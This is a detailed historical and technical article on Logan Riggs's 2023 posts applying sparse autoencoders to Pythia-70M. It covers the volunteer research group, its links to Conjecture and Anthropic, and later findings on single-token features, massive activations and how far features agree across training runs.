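# Logan Riggs's 2023 post "Really Strong Features Found in Residual Stream" and the first volunteer work on sparse autoencoders

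## Sparse autoencoders and the volunteers who took them up in 2023

In July 2023 Logan Riggs, a researcher who also publishes as Logan Smith, posted *Really Strong Features Found in Residual Stream* on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites for AI safety research. The short, admittedly hurried post reported that a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on the internal activity of a language model, had found more than 3,000 features in the model Pythia-70M, many of which a person could interpret. This was an early public sign that the method worked on a real language model. The work came from a loose group of volunteers, whose paper appeared some weeks before a better-known one from the AI company Anthropic.

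### Neurons, features and superposition

Pythia-70M is a transformer, the design behind most language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers, the residual stream, at each token position. Every layer reads this vector and adds to it, and the final version determines which token the model predicts next. Each layer contains a feed-forward block, or MLP. Its units are the model's neurons, and their values are the MLP activations. In Pythia-70M, the residual stream is 512 numbers wide, and each MLP has 2,048 neurons.

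These numbers are hard to read because many neurons respond to more than one kind of thing. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and they call a unit that responds to only one kind of thing monosemantic. The individual numbers in the residual stream are no easier to read. In the volunteers' paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) saw little reason to expect these numbers to correspond to anything meaningful.

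Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., September 2022) offered a leading explanation. It studied how small networks can store more features than they have neurons. A 512-dimensional space can hold only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold far more that are nearly perpendicular. A network could therefore give each feature its own direction and accept some overlap. This arrangement, called superposition, is useful only if few features are active at once, since otherwise the overlapping directions interfere with each other.

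Superposition is still a hypothesis, and in 2026 it was directly challenged. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the field misread its classic evidence, including a famous neuron in an image model that fires for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata blames architectural problems and weak tools, and reports that ordinary architectural improvements make 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that model's last layer easy to interpret. A companion paper on language models, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), finds that MLP neurons are sparse, predictable and can be described concisely. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and others dispute it, as the title of The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* suggests. If the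 argument holds, it removes much of the reason for training sparse autoencoders on MLP activations. It applies less directly to the residual stream, which has no neurons of its own.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If superposition occurs, the features cannot be recovered from the activations alone, as Huben (2023) showed with linear algebra in *Explaining "Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders"*. The model has *h* features in a space of *n* dimensions, where *h* is larger than *n*. Multiplying the list of feature strengths by an *n*-by-*h* matrix gives the activations. This matrix has no inverse that would recover the strengths, because many different lists of strengths give the same activations. Recovering them requires the further assumption that only a few features are active at a time and that their strengths are positive.

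For example, three arrows of length 1, set 120 degrees apart in a plane, add up to zero. A vector equal to the first arrow can therefore be written as that arrow alone, or as twice that arrow plus the other two. Both descriptions are exact, but the strengths add up to 1 in the first and 4 in the second. A rule that favours small totals selects the single arrow.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) applies this rule to millions of activation vectors. In the version that Cunningham and colleagues used, an encoder first turns an activation vector **x** into a list of feature strengths **c**:

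$$\mathbf{c} = \mathrm{ReLU}(M\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b})$$

Each row of the matrix *M* is one feature direction. Multiplying by *M* measures how far **x** points along each direction, the learned offset **b** shifts each result up or down, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, so that most features stay off. The decoder then rebuilds the activations by adding up the active directions, each multiplied by its strength:

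$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = M^{T}\mathbf{c} = \sum_i c_i\,\mathbf{f}_i$$

Here **f**ᵢ is the *i*-th row of *M*, and the full set of rows is the dictionary. Its size is a free choice: a dictionary four times as large as Pythia-70M's residual stream has 2,048 features. Training adjusts *M* and **b** to make the following loss small:

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \alpha\|\mathbf{c}\|_1$$

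The squared term measures the reconstruction error, the part of the original vector that the SAE fails to rebuild. The other term, the L1 penalty, is the sum of all feature strengths multiplied by a constant α. If α is zero, the loss does not favor using few features over many, and if α is too high, too few features are active to reconstruct the vector well. Cunningham and colleagues also fixed every feature direction at the same length, because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the strengths and stretching the directions, without reducing the number of active features.

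Riggs gave a worked case in a post of 5 July 2023, a few days before the one on the residual stream. The input was the text " Let u be f(8). Let w", and the vector to rebuild was the 2,048 MLP activations in layer 2 of Pythia-70M at the last token, " w". Two features did nearly all the work:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = 4\,\mathbf{f}_{\text{letter w}} + 7\,\mathbf{f}_{\text{Let [letter]}}$$

One feature stands for the letter "w", and the other for "Let" followed by a single letter such as x, w or n. Most other entries of **c** are zero, so the strengths add up to about 11 and the penalty is about 11α. The SAE learned both directions without any labels for letters or algebra, and Riggs named them.

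An SAE trained with an L1 penalty tends to find the right feature but understate its strength, as a reader of the early work showed with a simple example. If an SAE with one feature has to reconstruct the number 2, and its loss is the squared error plus the size of its guess, the best guess is 1.5. Raising the guess from 1.5 to 2 would add 0.5 to the penalty but reduce the squared error by only 0.25.

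### From Conjecture to a Discord channel

The volunteers got the idea of using such a simple network from Conjecture, an AI safety company. On 13 December 2022 three of its researchers, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, published Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They made artificial "activations" by mixing a few known feature directions at a time, from a set with twice as many directions as dimensions, and trained SAEs on the mixtures. To check whether the SAEs had recovered the original directions, they computed the cosine similarity between each one and its closest match in the learned dictionary, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They were slightly surprised that the SAEs recovered the true features almost completely across a nearly tenfold range of penalties.

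A real language model has no list of true features to check against, so the three compared dictionaries of different sizes with one another. They reasoned that agreement would suggest the dictionaries were right, since there are many ways to be wrong and only one way to be right. The dictionaries often disagreed when trained on the MLP activations of a small six-layer transformer. Conjecture released the report anyway so that others could build on the toy result in parallel. In it, the three also gave a weak estimate of more than 100,000 features in a model with a residual stream 256 numbers wide, and warned that extracting features from the largest models might cost more than training those models. Sharkey later regretted giving the figure because many readers took it more seriously than its caveats warranted.

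In April 2023, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge reported better results in *Minor sparse coding update*, which presented slides on work from January and February with a tiny model whose residual stream was only 16 numbers wide. This time the comparison between dictionaries looked much more like the toy data, and they suspected that they had badly undertrained the earlier SAEs. They guessed that one layer held between 512 and 1,024 features, about 600 of them easy to label, such as one for the full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr". They were open about their doubts, and several entries in their random sample of labels read "Polysemantic?". They listed larger models and a comparison with neurons and random directions among the next steps, which is close to what the volunteers went on to do.

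Riggs wrote about the new work to Sharkey, a slight acquaintance from the online research programme AI Safety Camp. This led Riggs to collaborate with Hoagy Cunningham, whom Sharkey was mentoring through MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. On 2 June 2023 Riggs and Cunningham announced in *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* (2023) that they had reproduced the toy result. Adam Shai had also replicated it, as had Trenton Bricken at Anthropic, later the first author of *Towards Monosemanticity*. Riggs and Cunningham put their code on GitHub because Conjecture's was proprietary.

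*[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers* (2023) followed two weeks later. Riggs and Cunningham now used a transformer they had built themselves, with a residual stream of 32 numbers, which took about nine hours to train on four consumer graphics cards. When they matched each feature to its nearest counterpart in a larger dictionary, the similarities fell into two groups. Some features had a nearly identical counterpart, while the rest had similarities of around 0.25 to 0.4, about what random directions would give. Larger dictionaries contained more features with a nearly identical counterpart, but also many more without one. Riggs and Cunningham noted that the texts that most strongly activated the matched features often had a clear theme, but that this proved little until someone compared the features with ordinary neurons.

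The same post corrected a mistake in the original loss. Conjecture had divided the L1 penalty by the number of features in the dictionary, so doubling the dictionary halved the pressure towards sparsity. The best value of α therefore changed with dictionary size, producing diagonal bands in every chart of the two. Robert Huben, another member of the group, drew the diagram showing that the bands corresponded to a constant ratio of dictionary size to α. Once the group dropped the division, one value of α worked for a wide range of sizes. Sharkey, who called the division "pretty silly", recalls that Riggs found the problem, but says this from memory.

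By then the project had a channel on the Discord server of EleutherAI, an open research collective, where Cunningham, Huben, Aidan Ewart and others discussed results as they came in. The work suited a group without a laboratory because training one SAE took under an hour on a single data-centre GPU. But they lacked money to score features with OpenAI's language models, and the post of 16 June asked readers for a few thousand dollars. OpenAI later gave them credits, and the cloud company CoreWeave provided computing power through EleutherAI. People had joined as volunteers, but by September the Long Term Future Fund was supporting Riggs and Huben had a grant from Open Philanthropy.

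### Who published first

Anthropic's interpretability team described its work on dictionary learning in *Circuits Updates* (2023), dated May, about two months before Riggs's July posts and well before Anthropic's October paper. The team wrote that it was now concentrating on using this method to extract features from trained models, and cited the Conjecture report. Its experiments on real models had been interesting but inconclusive, and it did not present a set of features. The team liked SAEs in principle because they seemed less likely to find features that the model itself could not use, but had found them fragile and sensitive to their settings.

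The volunteers' paper followed in September 2023, and Bricken and colleagues published theirs on 4 October, crediting the interim reports and the volunteers' manuscript as independent investigations of the same approach. Three days later, Huben (2023) remarked in *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours* on how similar the two papers were. People still confuse the order. For example, one reviewer on LessWrong called the earlier work a reproduction of Anthropic's, then withdrew the remark when a commenter pointed to the dates. The conference version, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024), has a different author order, so the same paper is cited under two names.

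In a profile on a funding site, Riggs Smith describes having been "on the first SAE paper in 2023", which is fair if read narrowly. Sparse dictionary learning goes back to vision research in the 1990s, and Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that Yun and others had applied it to a language model's residual stream in 2021. Sharkey estimates that the Conjecture report brought progress forward by between 0.1 and 4 months. Sharkey is an interested party, but even the upper end of this estimate implies that Anthropic would have arrived at much the same place without the report.

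### How the work spread

Riggs's July post ended with a call for more people to join the work. Riggs offered to answer questions and help them get set up, but not to mentor them. Later in 2023 Riggs still thought that a shortage of researchers was holding the work back more than a shortage of computing power, and so chose to concentrate on "flashy, fun applications". The tools were freely available, and Riggs posted dictionaries for Pythia models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the oldest last updated on 20 July 2023. David Udell, whom Riggs had pointed towards the method, repeated the Pythia work independently and by late September had extended it to Llama-2 7B, which is about a hundred times larger.

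LessWrong's *Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)* index lists forum posts about the work that followed. Sam Marks released open-source dictionaries and training code in December 2023. Joseph Bloom published SAEs for every residual-stream layer of GPT-2 Small in February 2024, and in March the website Neuronpedia was announced as a platform for SAE research. By that summer, interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI were posting their own SAE results.

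In July 2026 Riggs, by then helping to run a research fellowship, described meeting people as the main benefit of publishing on LessWrong. Besides the message to Sharkey, a comment on someone else's post about a variant of SAEs led a year later to joint work on tensor networks, a different route to interpretable models. Three start-ups also got in touch, but none interested Riggs. Writing posts had also made Riggs better at explaining technical work clearly. Readers had offered interesting ideas about the research but "nothing game-changing", and most of the good ideas came from conversations of half an hour or more. Riggs offered this as one person's experience and asked others for theirs.

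## What Riggs found by inspecting single features

For each of the two July posts, Riggs trained SAEs on one layer of Pythia-70M and then examined individual features by hand. The 5 July post was about the MLP activations, and most of it described a single feature. The next post covered seven features from the residual stream more briefly.

### The LaTeX dollar sign

For *(tentatively) Found 600+ Monosemantic Features in a Small LM Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Riggs used the MLP activations in layer 2 (the third of the model's six layers, counting from zero). Riggs expected the layer to eventually yield 8,000 to 16,000 features. To pick out promising ones, Riggs compared two separately trained dictionaries, as Conjecture had done, and ranked features by max cosine similarity (MCS), which is a feature's similarity to its closest match in the other dictionary. Riggs inspected only the top 70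 features by hand, at about two minutes each, so the figure of 600 is presumably based on MCS.

Riggs examined feature 52, which had an MCS of about 0.99, much more closely. Riggs ran 500,000 tokens through the model and found that the feature was most active on dollar signs that open a formula in LaTeX, a typesetting language for mathematics. It was inactive on dollar signs that close a formula. In one text, its strength was 3.5 at the first opening dollar sign and 5 at the second.

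Riggs then deleted the earlier tokens of a text one at a time, rerunning the model each time. Deleting ")$", the end of the previous formula, lowered the feature's strength at the last dollar sign from 5 to 3.5. Deleting words such as "where", "let" or "for" also lowered it, and no deletion raised it by more than 0.08. The feature therefore depended on the mathematical context as well as on the dollar sign.

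These checks concern what turns the feature on. To find out what the feature does, Riggs subtracted its contribution from the MLP activations **x** and let the model carry on from there:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - c_{52}\,\mathbf{f}_{52}$$

Among the tokens that actually came next in the texts, only those related to LaTeX seemed to change in probability, some up and some down.

A feature can mean different things at strong and weak activations, and a list of top examples shows only the strong ones. Riggs therefore sampled texts from every range of activation. They were still mostly LaTeX, but one of the weakest, at 0.14, was "$ 100 billion tariff". This suggested that mathematical words might raise the feature's activation and financial words might lower it. Riggs tested this with invented sentences, in which the word "sold" immediately lowered the activation and mathematical words raised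 it. Riggs also put each token in the vocabulary in front of " for all $". Tokens that close a LaTeX formula raised the activation most. Only 97 tokens lowered it, and those that lowered it most were related to money. However, when Riggs fed the model single tokens without any context, the most activating token fitted the hypothesis but the others did not. Riggs thought such inputs might be too unlike normal text to count.

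These findings would matter little if the SAE had simply copied a neuron that was already monosemantic. In the ten texts with the strongest activations, 3 neurons were above 0.5 every time, and 60 were above the 80th percentile of their own range. Riggs concluded that the feature combined somewhere between 3 and 80 neurons, or perhaps several hundred, depending on the threshold. For comparison, Riggs examined a feature from another dictionary that had in effect learned to copy single neurons, and could not think of any hypothesis about what that feature represented. The comparison is informative but narrow, because Riggs had chosen feature 52 for combining many neurons and noted that the model also had some meaningful monosemantic neurons.

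Riggs also reported two failures. The logit lens, which multiplies a feature's direction by the model's output matrix to show which next tokens the feature favours, gave nothing meaningful for the dollar-sign feature or for the ten features with the highest MCS. Riggs also searched the whole vocabulary for the tokens whose scores changed most when he removed the feature, but found nonsense. This weakens the earlier result, since the effects looked sensible only among tokens that occurred in the text.

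Features with a low MCS were mostly dead, activating fewer than ten times in the 500,000 tokens. More of the others looked polysemantic, but some were clear, such as feature 1580, which affected the model's prediction only right after "rom", as in "romberg". In an update, Riggs reported finding more such features after training on more data. One dictionary can evidently contain a meaningful feature that another lacks.

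### Seven features in the residual stream

The next post claimed more than 3,000 features and described the effect of removing them as "intuitive & strong". Riggs described the setup in a comment after a reader asked for it. The SAEs read the residual stream just after layer 2, and their dictionaries had 512 to 4,096 features, which is one, two, four and eight times the width of the stream. Again, the larger dictionaries contained more closely matched features. The texts came from Pile-10k, a small sample of Pythia's training corpus. Riggs cut them to 25 tokens each, so a feature that depends on a longer stretch of text could not have shown up.

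The logit lens worked better on the residual stream than on MLP features. The output matrix takes the residual stream as input, so Riggs could apply it directly to a residual stream feature, whereas an MLP feature first has to pass through the block's output weights. Riggs left out a few tokens with unusually large vectors. The tokenizer may never produce these tokens.

| Riggs's label | Evidence in the post or comments |
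|---|---|
| German? | Examples from each range of activation, and the logit lens |
| Stack Exchange | Strength drops sharply without the "Q" that opens such pages in the Pile |
| Title case | Without the feature, the log-probability of " Of" in a title falls by 4 |
| Last name | Strength falls by about half without the first name; the logit lens gives "Jr", "Sr" and endings such as "worth" |
| [word] and [word] | The logit lens gives "alike" and "respectively" |
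| Beginning and end of first sentence? | Deleting earlier words has little effect |
| On | The logit lens gives continuations such as "behalf" and "shore" |

The title-case result is the largest effect for which Riggs gave a number. A fall of 4 in the natural logarithm of a probability divides the probability by *e*⁴, or about 55. A probability of 55 percent for " Of", for example, would fall to about 1 percent. Other title-case texts showed the effect too, but Riggs did not report an average.

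One reader pointed out that a feature like this might come mostly from the embedding, the vector that a model assigns to each token before any layer has run. A capitalised " Of" has a different embedding from " of", so the model would not need to compute anything to tell them apart. Riggs replied that the embedding could not fully explain a feature that changed when an earlier token was deleted, as the Stack Exchange feature did and the last-name one partly did. Riggs acknowledged that the deletion test can miss dependencies, because if either of two earlier words is enough to activate a feature, deleting just one of them changes nothing.

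The same reader was most impressed by "[word] and [word]", since nothing in a word's embedding shows that "and" came before it. Another reader suggested the simpler description "the previous token is ' and'". That would make it one of a family of features that record the previous token, which a model needs to continue patterns from earlier in a text. The SAE may have found the one for "and" only because "and" is so common. Riggs thought this was mostly right, but said that deleting the word before "and" sometimes had a significant effect too, and he wasn't sure why. The first reader's point still holds under the simpler description, because the model must still carry information from one token to the next. But the evidence does not establish a feature for pairs of words joined by "and".

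The headline figure of 3,000 features is harder to trace. It cannot be the size of the dictionary behind the examples, which had about 2,000 features (four times 512). If it came from the dictionary of 4,096, about three quarters of those features must have counted. If Riggs added up several dictionaries, the same feature may have counted more than once. Riggs also remarked, without explanation, that the model was "actually named 160M". Pythia-160M has a residual stream 768 numbers wide, which would give a dictionary of 3,072 features at the same ratio, but Riggs's figure of "2k" fits the smaller model. In any case, nobody had read 3,000 features, and Riggs chose the seven examples shown because they were more interesting than most.

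Riggs considered the exact meaning of each feature less important than two properties of the whole dictionary. The dictionary should represent the original activations faithfully, with low reconstruction error and little effect on perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. It should also offer a simple way to specify traits such as honesty. Riggs wrote as if the SAE already had the first property, but gave no figure for reconstruction error or perplexity. None of the seven features concerned honesty. Riggs said that both properties needed plenty of further work and that the comparison with baselines was still to come, and later experiments took up all three.

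### Why most features were single words

Most features in the residual stream stood for a single word, or for a few related ones such as "not" and "'t". Removing a feature mainly changed which word the model predicted next. This raised the worry that an SAE might produce little more than a list of tokens, which the tokenizer already provides. When the group announced its paper in September, it responded by citing features for medical, biological, German and Stack Exchange text. These examples show that SAEs can find features of the wider context, but not how often they do.

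Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, quantified this for the SAEs Joseph Bloom trained on GPT-2 Small. They estimated that 35 to 45 percent of the features mainly reconstruct common single tokens, and that almost 70 percent reconstruct common pairs. They also read the first 21 features of the layer-8 SAE and judged more than half of them uninteresting, including features for "told", "example" and "Pier".

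They gave two reasons. First, the activations at a token look much like those the model produces for that token with no other text before it. In the models they tested, including Gemma 2B, the activations matched the current token's more closely than any other token's in the vocabulary more than 20 percent of the time, even in late layers. Second, some short sequences appear in the training text over a million times more often than others, so an SAE can lower its average error by devoting features to the most common sequences. As one would expect, Bloom's SAEs reconstructed common tokens more accurately than rare ones. In 2023, one of Riggs's readers had similarly remarked that training on ordinary text finds the most frequent features first.

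Dooms and Wilhelm proposed to store one vector **u**ₜ for each token *t* in a lookup table and add it to the reconstruction:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \sum_i c_i\,\mathbf{f}_i + \mathbf{d} + \mathbf{u}_t$$

Here **d** is a fixed offset. The table supplies what the token alone predicts, so the features can represent context. On layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, these SAEs needed about 25 percent fewer active features than ordinary ones to reach the same reconstruction quality, and fewer than 5 percent of their features responded strongly to a single token. In a blind test, Dooms and Wilhelm scored 20 features from each SAE for complexity, from 1 for single tokens to 5 for deep meaning. Adding the table raised the average from 1.1 to 2.9 for the standard design, and from 1.7 to 3.0 for one that keeps only a fixed number of features active. They warned that such a small sample gave only a preliminary indication.

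The table also adds about 50,000 vectors, one for each token, and a commenter on the forum version of *Tokenized SAEs* asked whether these extra vectors alone explained the gain. One of the two replied that an SAE with a table and a dictionary eight times the width of the stream beat an ordinary SAE with a dictionary 64 times the width. This largely answers the objection, although the larger SAE was still improving slightly faster when training stopped. The commenter suggested a longer run with equal numbers of vectors, which would have been a cleaner test.

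Riggs used a very small model, which may have made the problem look worse than it is in larger ones. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity*, a 2026 analysis of 3.5 million features in five models, finds that features for a single token and its variants are concentrated in layer 0 and, in residual-stream SAEs, become much rarer as models get larger. Its definition of these features is stricter than Dooms and Wilhelm's, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

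### The first sentence and the outlier dimensions

The feature for the beginning and end of the first sentence had the highest MCS of any Riggs found, across many layers and model sizes. Riggs thought it matched the "emergent outlier dimensions" described by Tim Dettmers, who studies how to run large models at lower numerical precision, but said that showing this would take more work. In September 2023, Riggs and Aidan Ewart warned in *Sparse Autoencoders Future Work* that such dimensions activate strongly on most tokens, especially the first.

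A closer match came in 2024, when Sun, Chen and colleagues reported in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that a few values in the residual stream are far larger than the rest. In LLaMA2-7B the largest was around 2,000, about 10,000 times the median. These values occurred in two fixed dimensions, at the first token of a text and at the first full stop or line break. In ordinary prose, those are the beginning and end of the first sentence.

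The values barely change from one text to another, yet the model depends on them. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set just four of them to zero, average accuracy on a set of standard tests fell from 69 to 37 percent. Setting them to their average instead did no harm, so they work as constants and carry almost no information about the text. They are distinct from Dettmers's outliers, which are large at many tokens. LLaMA2-7B had ten outlier dimensions by Dettmers's definition, and neither of the two dimensions with massive activations was among them. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) draws the same distinction. Riggs was probably right that the feature reflected an oddity of the model's internals, but seems to have connected it with the wrong oddity.

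Pythia-70M is far smaller than LLaMA2-7B, and the usual definition of a massive activation requires a value above 100 that is also about 1,000 times the median. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues, 2025) studied nine Pythia models, including the 70M one, and found that this definition does not suit the small ones. In Pythia-14M the largest value was only 83 times the median, but it stood out from the others as in larger models. This makes the explanation plausible for Riggs's model but does not confirm it, because the ratio does not show which tokens have the large values.

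*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) explains why the first token is special in Llama and Qwen models. A token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first token can attend only to itself. Attention therefore transforms it the same way in every text, pushing it towards a direction that an early feed-forward block amplifies enormously. Over 98 percent of the vocabulary produced massive activations in first position, but few tokens did so in later positions. Full stops and line breaks attend mostly to themselves in the early layers, so they end up in a similar state. The account of the first token also fits Riggs's explanation that deleting the first word had little effect on the feature because the second word became the first.

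Tokens with massive activations usually become attention sinks, meaning that later tokens give them a large share of attention regardless of what the sink tokens mean. Sun, Canziani and colleagues showed that shrinking these activations need not reduce attention sinks. When they trained a model with an extra normalisation step after each block, the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 520, but the measured rate of attention sinks hardly changed, going from 46 to 45 percent. The details of the mechanism are still disputed. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that an earlier explanation holds for only a few models, and traces massive activations to a single channel in the input to the feed-forward block.

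Other SAEs learn a similar feature. OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that SAEs trained on GPT-2 Small always contain a feature for the first position. Its activation at the first token is usually between 14.6 and 14.8, while its activations elsewhere are much weaker and look uninterpretable. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) argues that features active on a large share of tokens have real functions in the model, so a first-position feature is not necessarily an error of the SAE. But any SAE can easily find a direction this large and constant, and cutting the texts to 25 tokens made one token in every 25 a first token. The feature on which Riggs's dictionaries agreed most closely therefore probably marked a position in the text and had little to do with the text's meaning. By September Riggs was also more cautious about MCS, writing that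 features shared by two dictionaries were "realer", followed by "maybe".

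## Comparisons with baselines, other training runs and random networks

Riggs had shown that a person could interpret selected features. Hoagy Cunningham published the promised comparison with baselines on 17 July 2023. The comparison required a score that worked for any feature and for any other method of choosing directions.

### Scoring features automatically

Cunningham used autointerpretation, a procedure that OpenAI researchers had published that May for single neurons. One language model describes what a feature responds to, and another tries to predict the feature's activations from the description alone:

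1. Take a 64-token fragment from each of the first 50,000 lines of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and record the feature's activation at every token.
2. Pick the 20 fragments with the highest activation. Show five of them to GPT-4, with the activations rescaled, and ask what the feature responds to.
3. Give the description to GPT-3.5 and ask it to predict the activation at every token of ten other fragments. Five come from the top 20 and five are random, provided the feature's activation varies within them.
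4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. This is the feature's score.

A low score can result from a confusing feature or a poor description. GPT-4 described one MLP feature as the dollar sign in financial data, and this description scored 0.38. In one text the feature's activations were 5.5 on "£", 3.7 on "€" and 4.9 on "$", so a description covering all currencies would probably have scored higher.

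The baselines were the raw dimensions (neurons, for the MLP), random directions, and directions from two standard statistical methods. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the activations vary most, and independent component analysis (ICA) finds directions that are as statistically independent as possible. Scoring was expensive, so Cunningham tested only 40 to 150 features per method.

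On MLP activations in layer 1 of Pythia-70M, the SAE features were clearly easier to interpret than all the baselines. The first 30 or so principal components were easy to interpret, but the other 2,000 were no better than neurons. Cunningham also checked whether the SAE's learned offsets gave it an unfair advantage. These are almost always negative, so ReLU removes weak activations and with them much of the noise. The features were still easier to interpret without their offsets, and adding similar offsets to neurons or random directions did not noticeably help. These results all come from a single MLP dictionary.

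In layer 2 of the residual stream, the SAE features initially scored no higher on average than the raw dimensions. But when Cunningham scored the top and random fragments separately, the SAE features beat every baseline on both.

This can happen because some raw dimensions stay high throughout a fragment, for instance in text made up largely of numbers. A description such as "numeric values" then lets GPT-3.5 predict high activations for the top fragments and low ones for the random fragments, even if it cannot tell one token in a fragment from the next. Suppose it predicts the correct average for each group and the same value for every token in that group. The correlation across all ten fragments is

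$$r = \sqrt{\frac{B}{B+W}}$$

where *B* is the variance due to the difference between the two averages and *W* is the variance within the groups. If activations average 8 in the top fragments and 1 in the random ones, with a standard deviation of 2 in each, then *B* is 12.25, *W* is 4 and *r* is 0.87. Within either group, however, the prediction never changes and so explains nothing. A sparse feature gains much less from the difference between groups, because it is off at most tokens even in its top fragments.

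Cunningham called the original null result misleading. The reasoning is sound, but Cunningham arrived at it only after seeing an unwelcome result, so it needed a new test.

### The September paper

In September, Cunningham and colleagues scored 150 features per method in each layer of Pythia-70M's residual stream. This time the SAE features scored well above the baselines in the early layers, even on the combined score. Their lead shrank with depth. They did about as well as ICA in layer 4 and barely better than the baselines in the last layer. Raw dimensions had been easier to interpret than random directions in July, but now they were not. One possible reason is that the group now set negative activations to zero for both.

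The paper lists the first five features in layer 1. Their order in the dictionary is arbitrary, so nobody had picked them for being clear:

| GPT-4's description, shortened | Score |
|---|---|
| Parts of names, especially last names | 0.33 |
| Actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| The letter "W" and words beginning with it | 0.55 |
| The number 5 and, more weakly, personal names and some nouns | 0.57 |
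| Legal terms and court cases | 0.19 |

The average score is about 0.31, and one description was worse than no description at all. The highest-scoring feature seems to respond to both a digit and people's names. A feature can therefore score well without being monosemantic, as long as its description covers everything it responds to.

The weak results in the last layer may be due to the scoring method. Features there may be easiest to understand by their effect on the next token, but GPT-4 was given only the texts that activated them. The group did find one last-layer feature that clearly predicts closing parentheses. The scores alone also don't support the theory behind the method, which is that the model stores more features than it has dimensions. Dictionaries with fewer features than the stream has dimensions scored about as well as larger ones, although the larger ones reconstruct the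 activations better.

Autointerpretation tests only what activates a feature. To find out whether features also affect the model's behaviour, the group used sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", which the model should complete with "Bob". They also ran the model on a version with another name, such as "Vanessa", in place of "Bob", and saved the feature strengths. They then returned to the original sentence and replaced some of its feature strengths with the saved ones:

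$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \sum_{j \in F} (\bar{c}_j - c_j)\,\mathbf{f}_j$$

Here *F* is the set of edited features and *c̄*ⱼ is the saved strength of feature *j*. A search algorithm ranked the features by how much editing each one moved the model's predictions towards those for the other name. In layer 11 of Pythia-410M, editing SAE features achieved the same shift as editing principal components, but with fewer and smaller edits. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty had no such advantage. However, the SAE edits could never reproduce the target predictions exactly, because the SAE does not capture everything in the activations. The experiment is better evidence that the model uses these features than any description of them, although it covers only one task.

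Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic studied a simpler model, a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons. They trained SAEs on 8 billion samples of its MLP activations, while the volunteers used 5 to 50 million activation vectors. One of the Anthropic researchers, without knowing which were which, rated 162 features and neurons on examples from the whole range of activation, a precaution Riggs had also taken with the dollar-sign feature. The median rating was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, on a scale where the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. Both groups found SAE features easier to interpret than neurons. Bricken and colleagues also found German and title-case features like those in Riggs's July post, and the same abundance of single-token features. They attributed this abundance to small dictionaries, which merge many features for one token in different contexts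 into a single feature.

### Agreement between training runs

Riggs had treated a high MCS as a sign that a feature was real. Cunningham's July scores partly supported this, since features with a high MCS were easier to interpret than the rest. But some of them were described as simply as "the indefinite article 'a'", and Cunningham suspected that common, simple features might be the most likely to have a high MCS. Riggs had also noticed meaningful features that appeared in only one dictionary.

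Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how many features two SAEs share when they differ only in the random seed, which sets their starting values. They trained both SAEs on the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They then paired each of the 32,768 features in one SAE with a feature in the other to maximize average similarity, and counted a pair as shared if its similarity was at least 0.7 for both encoder and decoder. The two SAEs shared 42 percent of their features. For SAEs with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 percent. With nine SAEs trained on the Pythia model, about 35 percent of the features in any one of them had no match in the other eight.

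Features without a match were harder to describe on average, but many were readable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.87 out of 1, but the feature paired with it in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. Readability is weak evidence that a feature is one of the model's own units, because if two runs divide the same activations into different sets of readable features, at most one set can be the model's own. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an SAE's features as a useful way of dividing the activations, not as a complete list of what the model uses.

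These figures probably exaggerate the problem for Riggs's dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose mostly used TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features at each token. SAEs with ReLU and an L1 penalty, like those of the volunteers, agreed more often, as did smaller dictionaries. Earlier studies of small ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 had found that over 90 percent of features were shared. But longer training also increased agreement, and the volunteers trained on much less text.

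*Aligned Training* (2026) attributes part of the disagreement to separate encoders and decoders, and to the freedom to scale one up and the other down. It reports that a modified training method makes both ReLU and TopK SAEs agree more. The SAEs in the volunteers' paper had neither problem, because they used a single matrix, with rows of fixed length, as both encoder and decoder.

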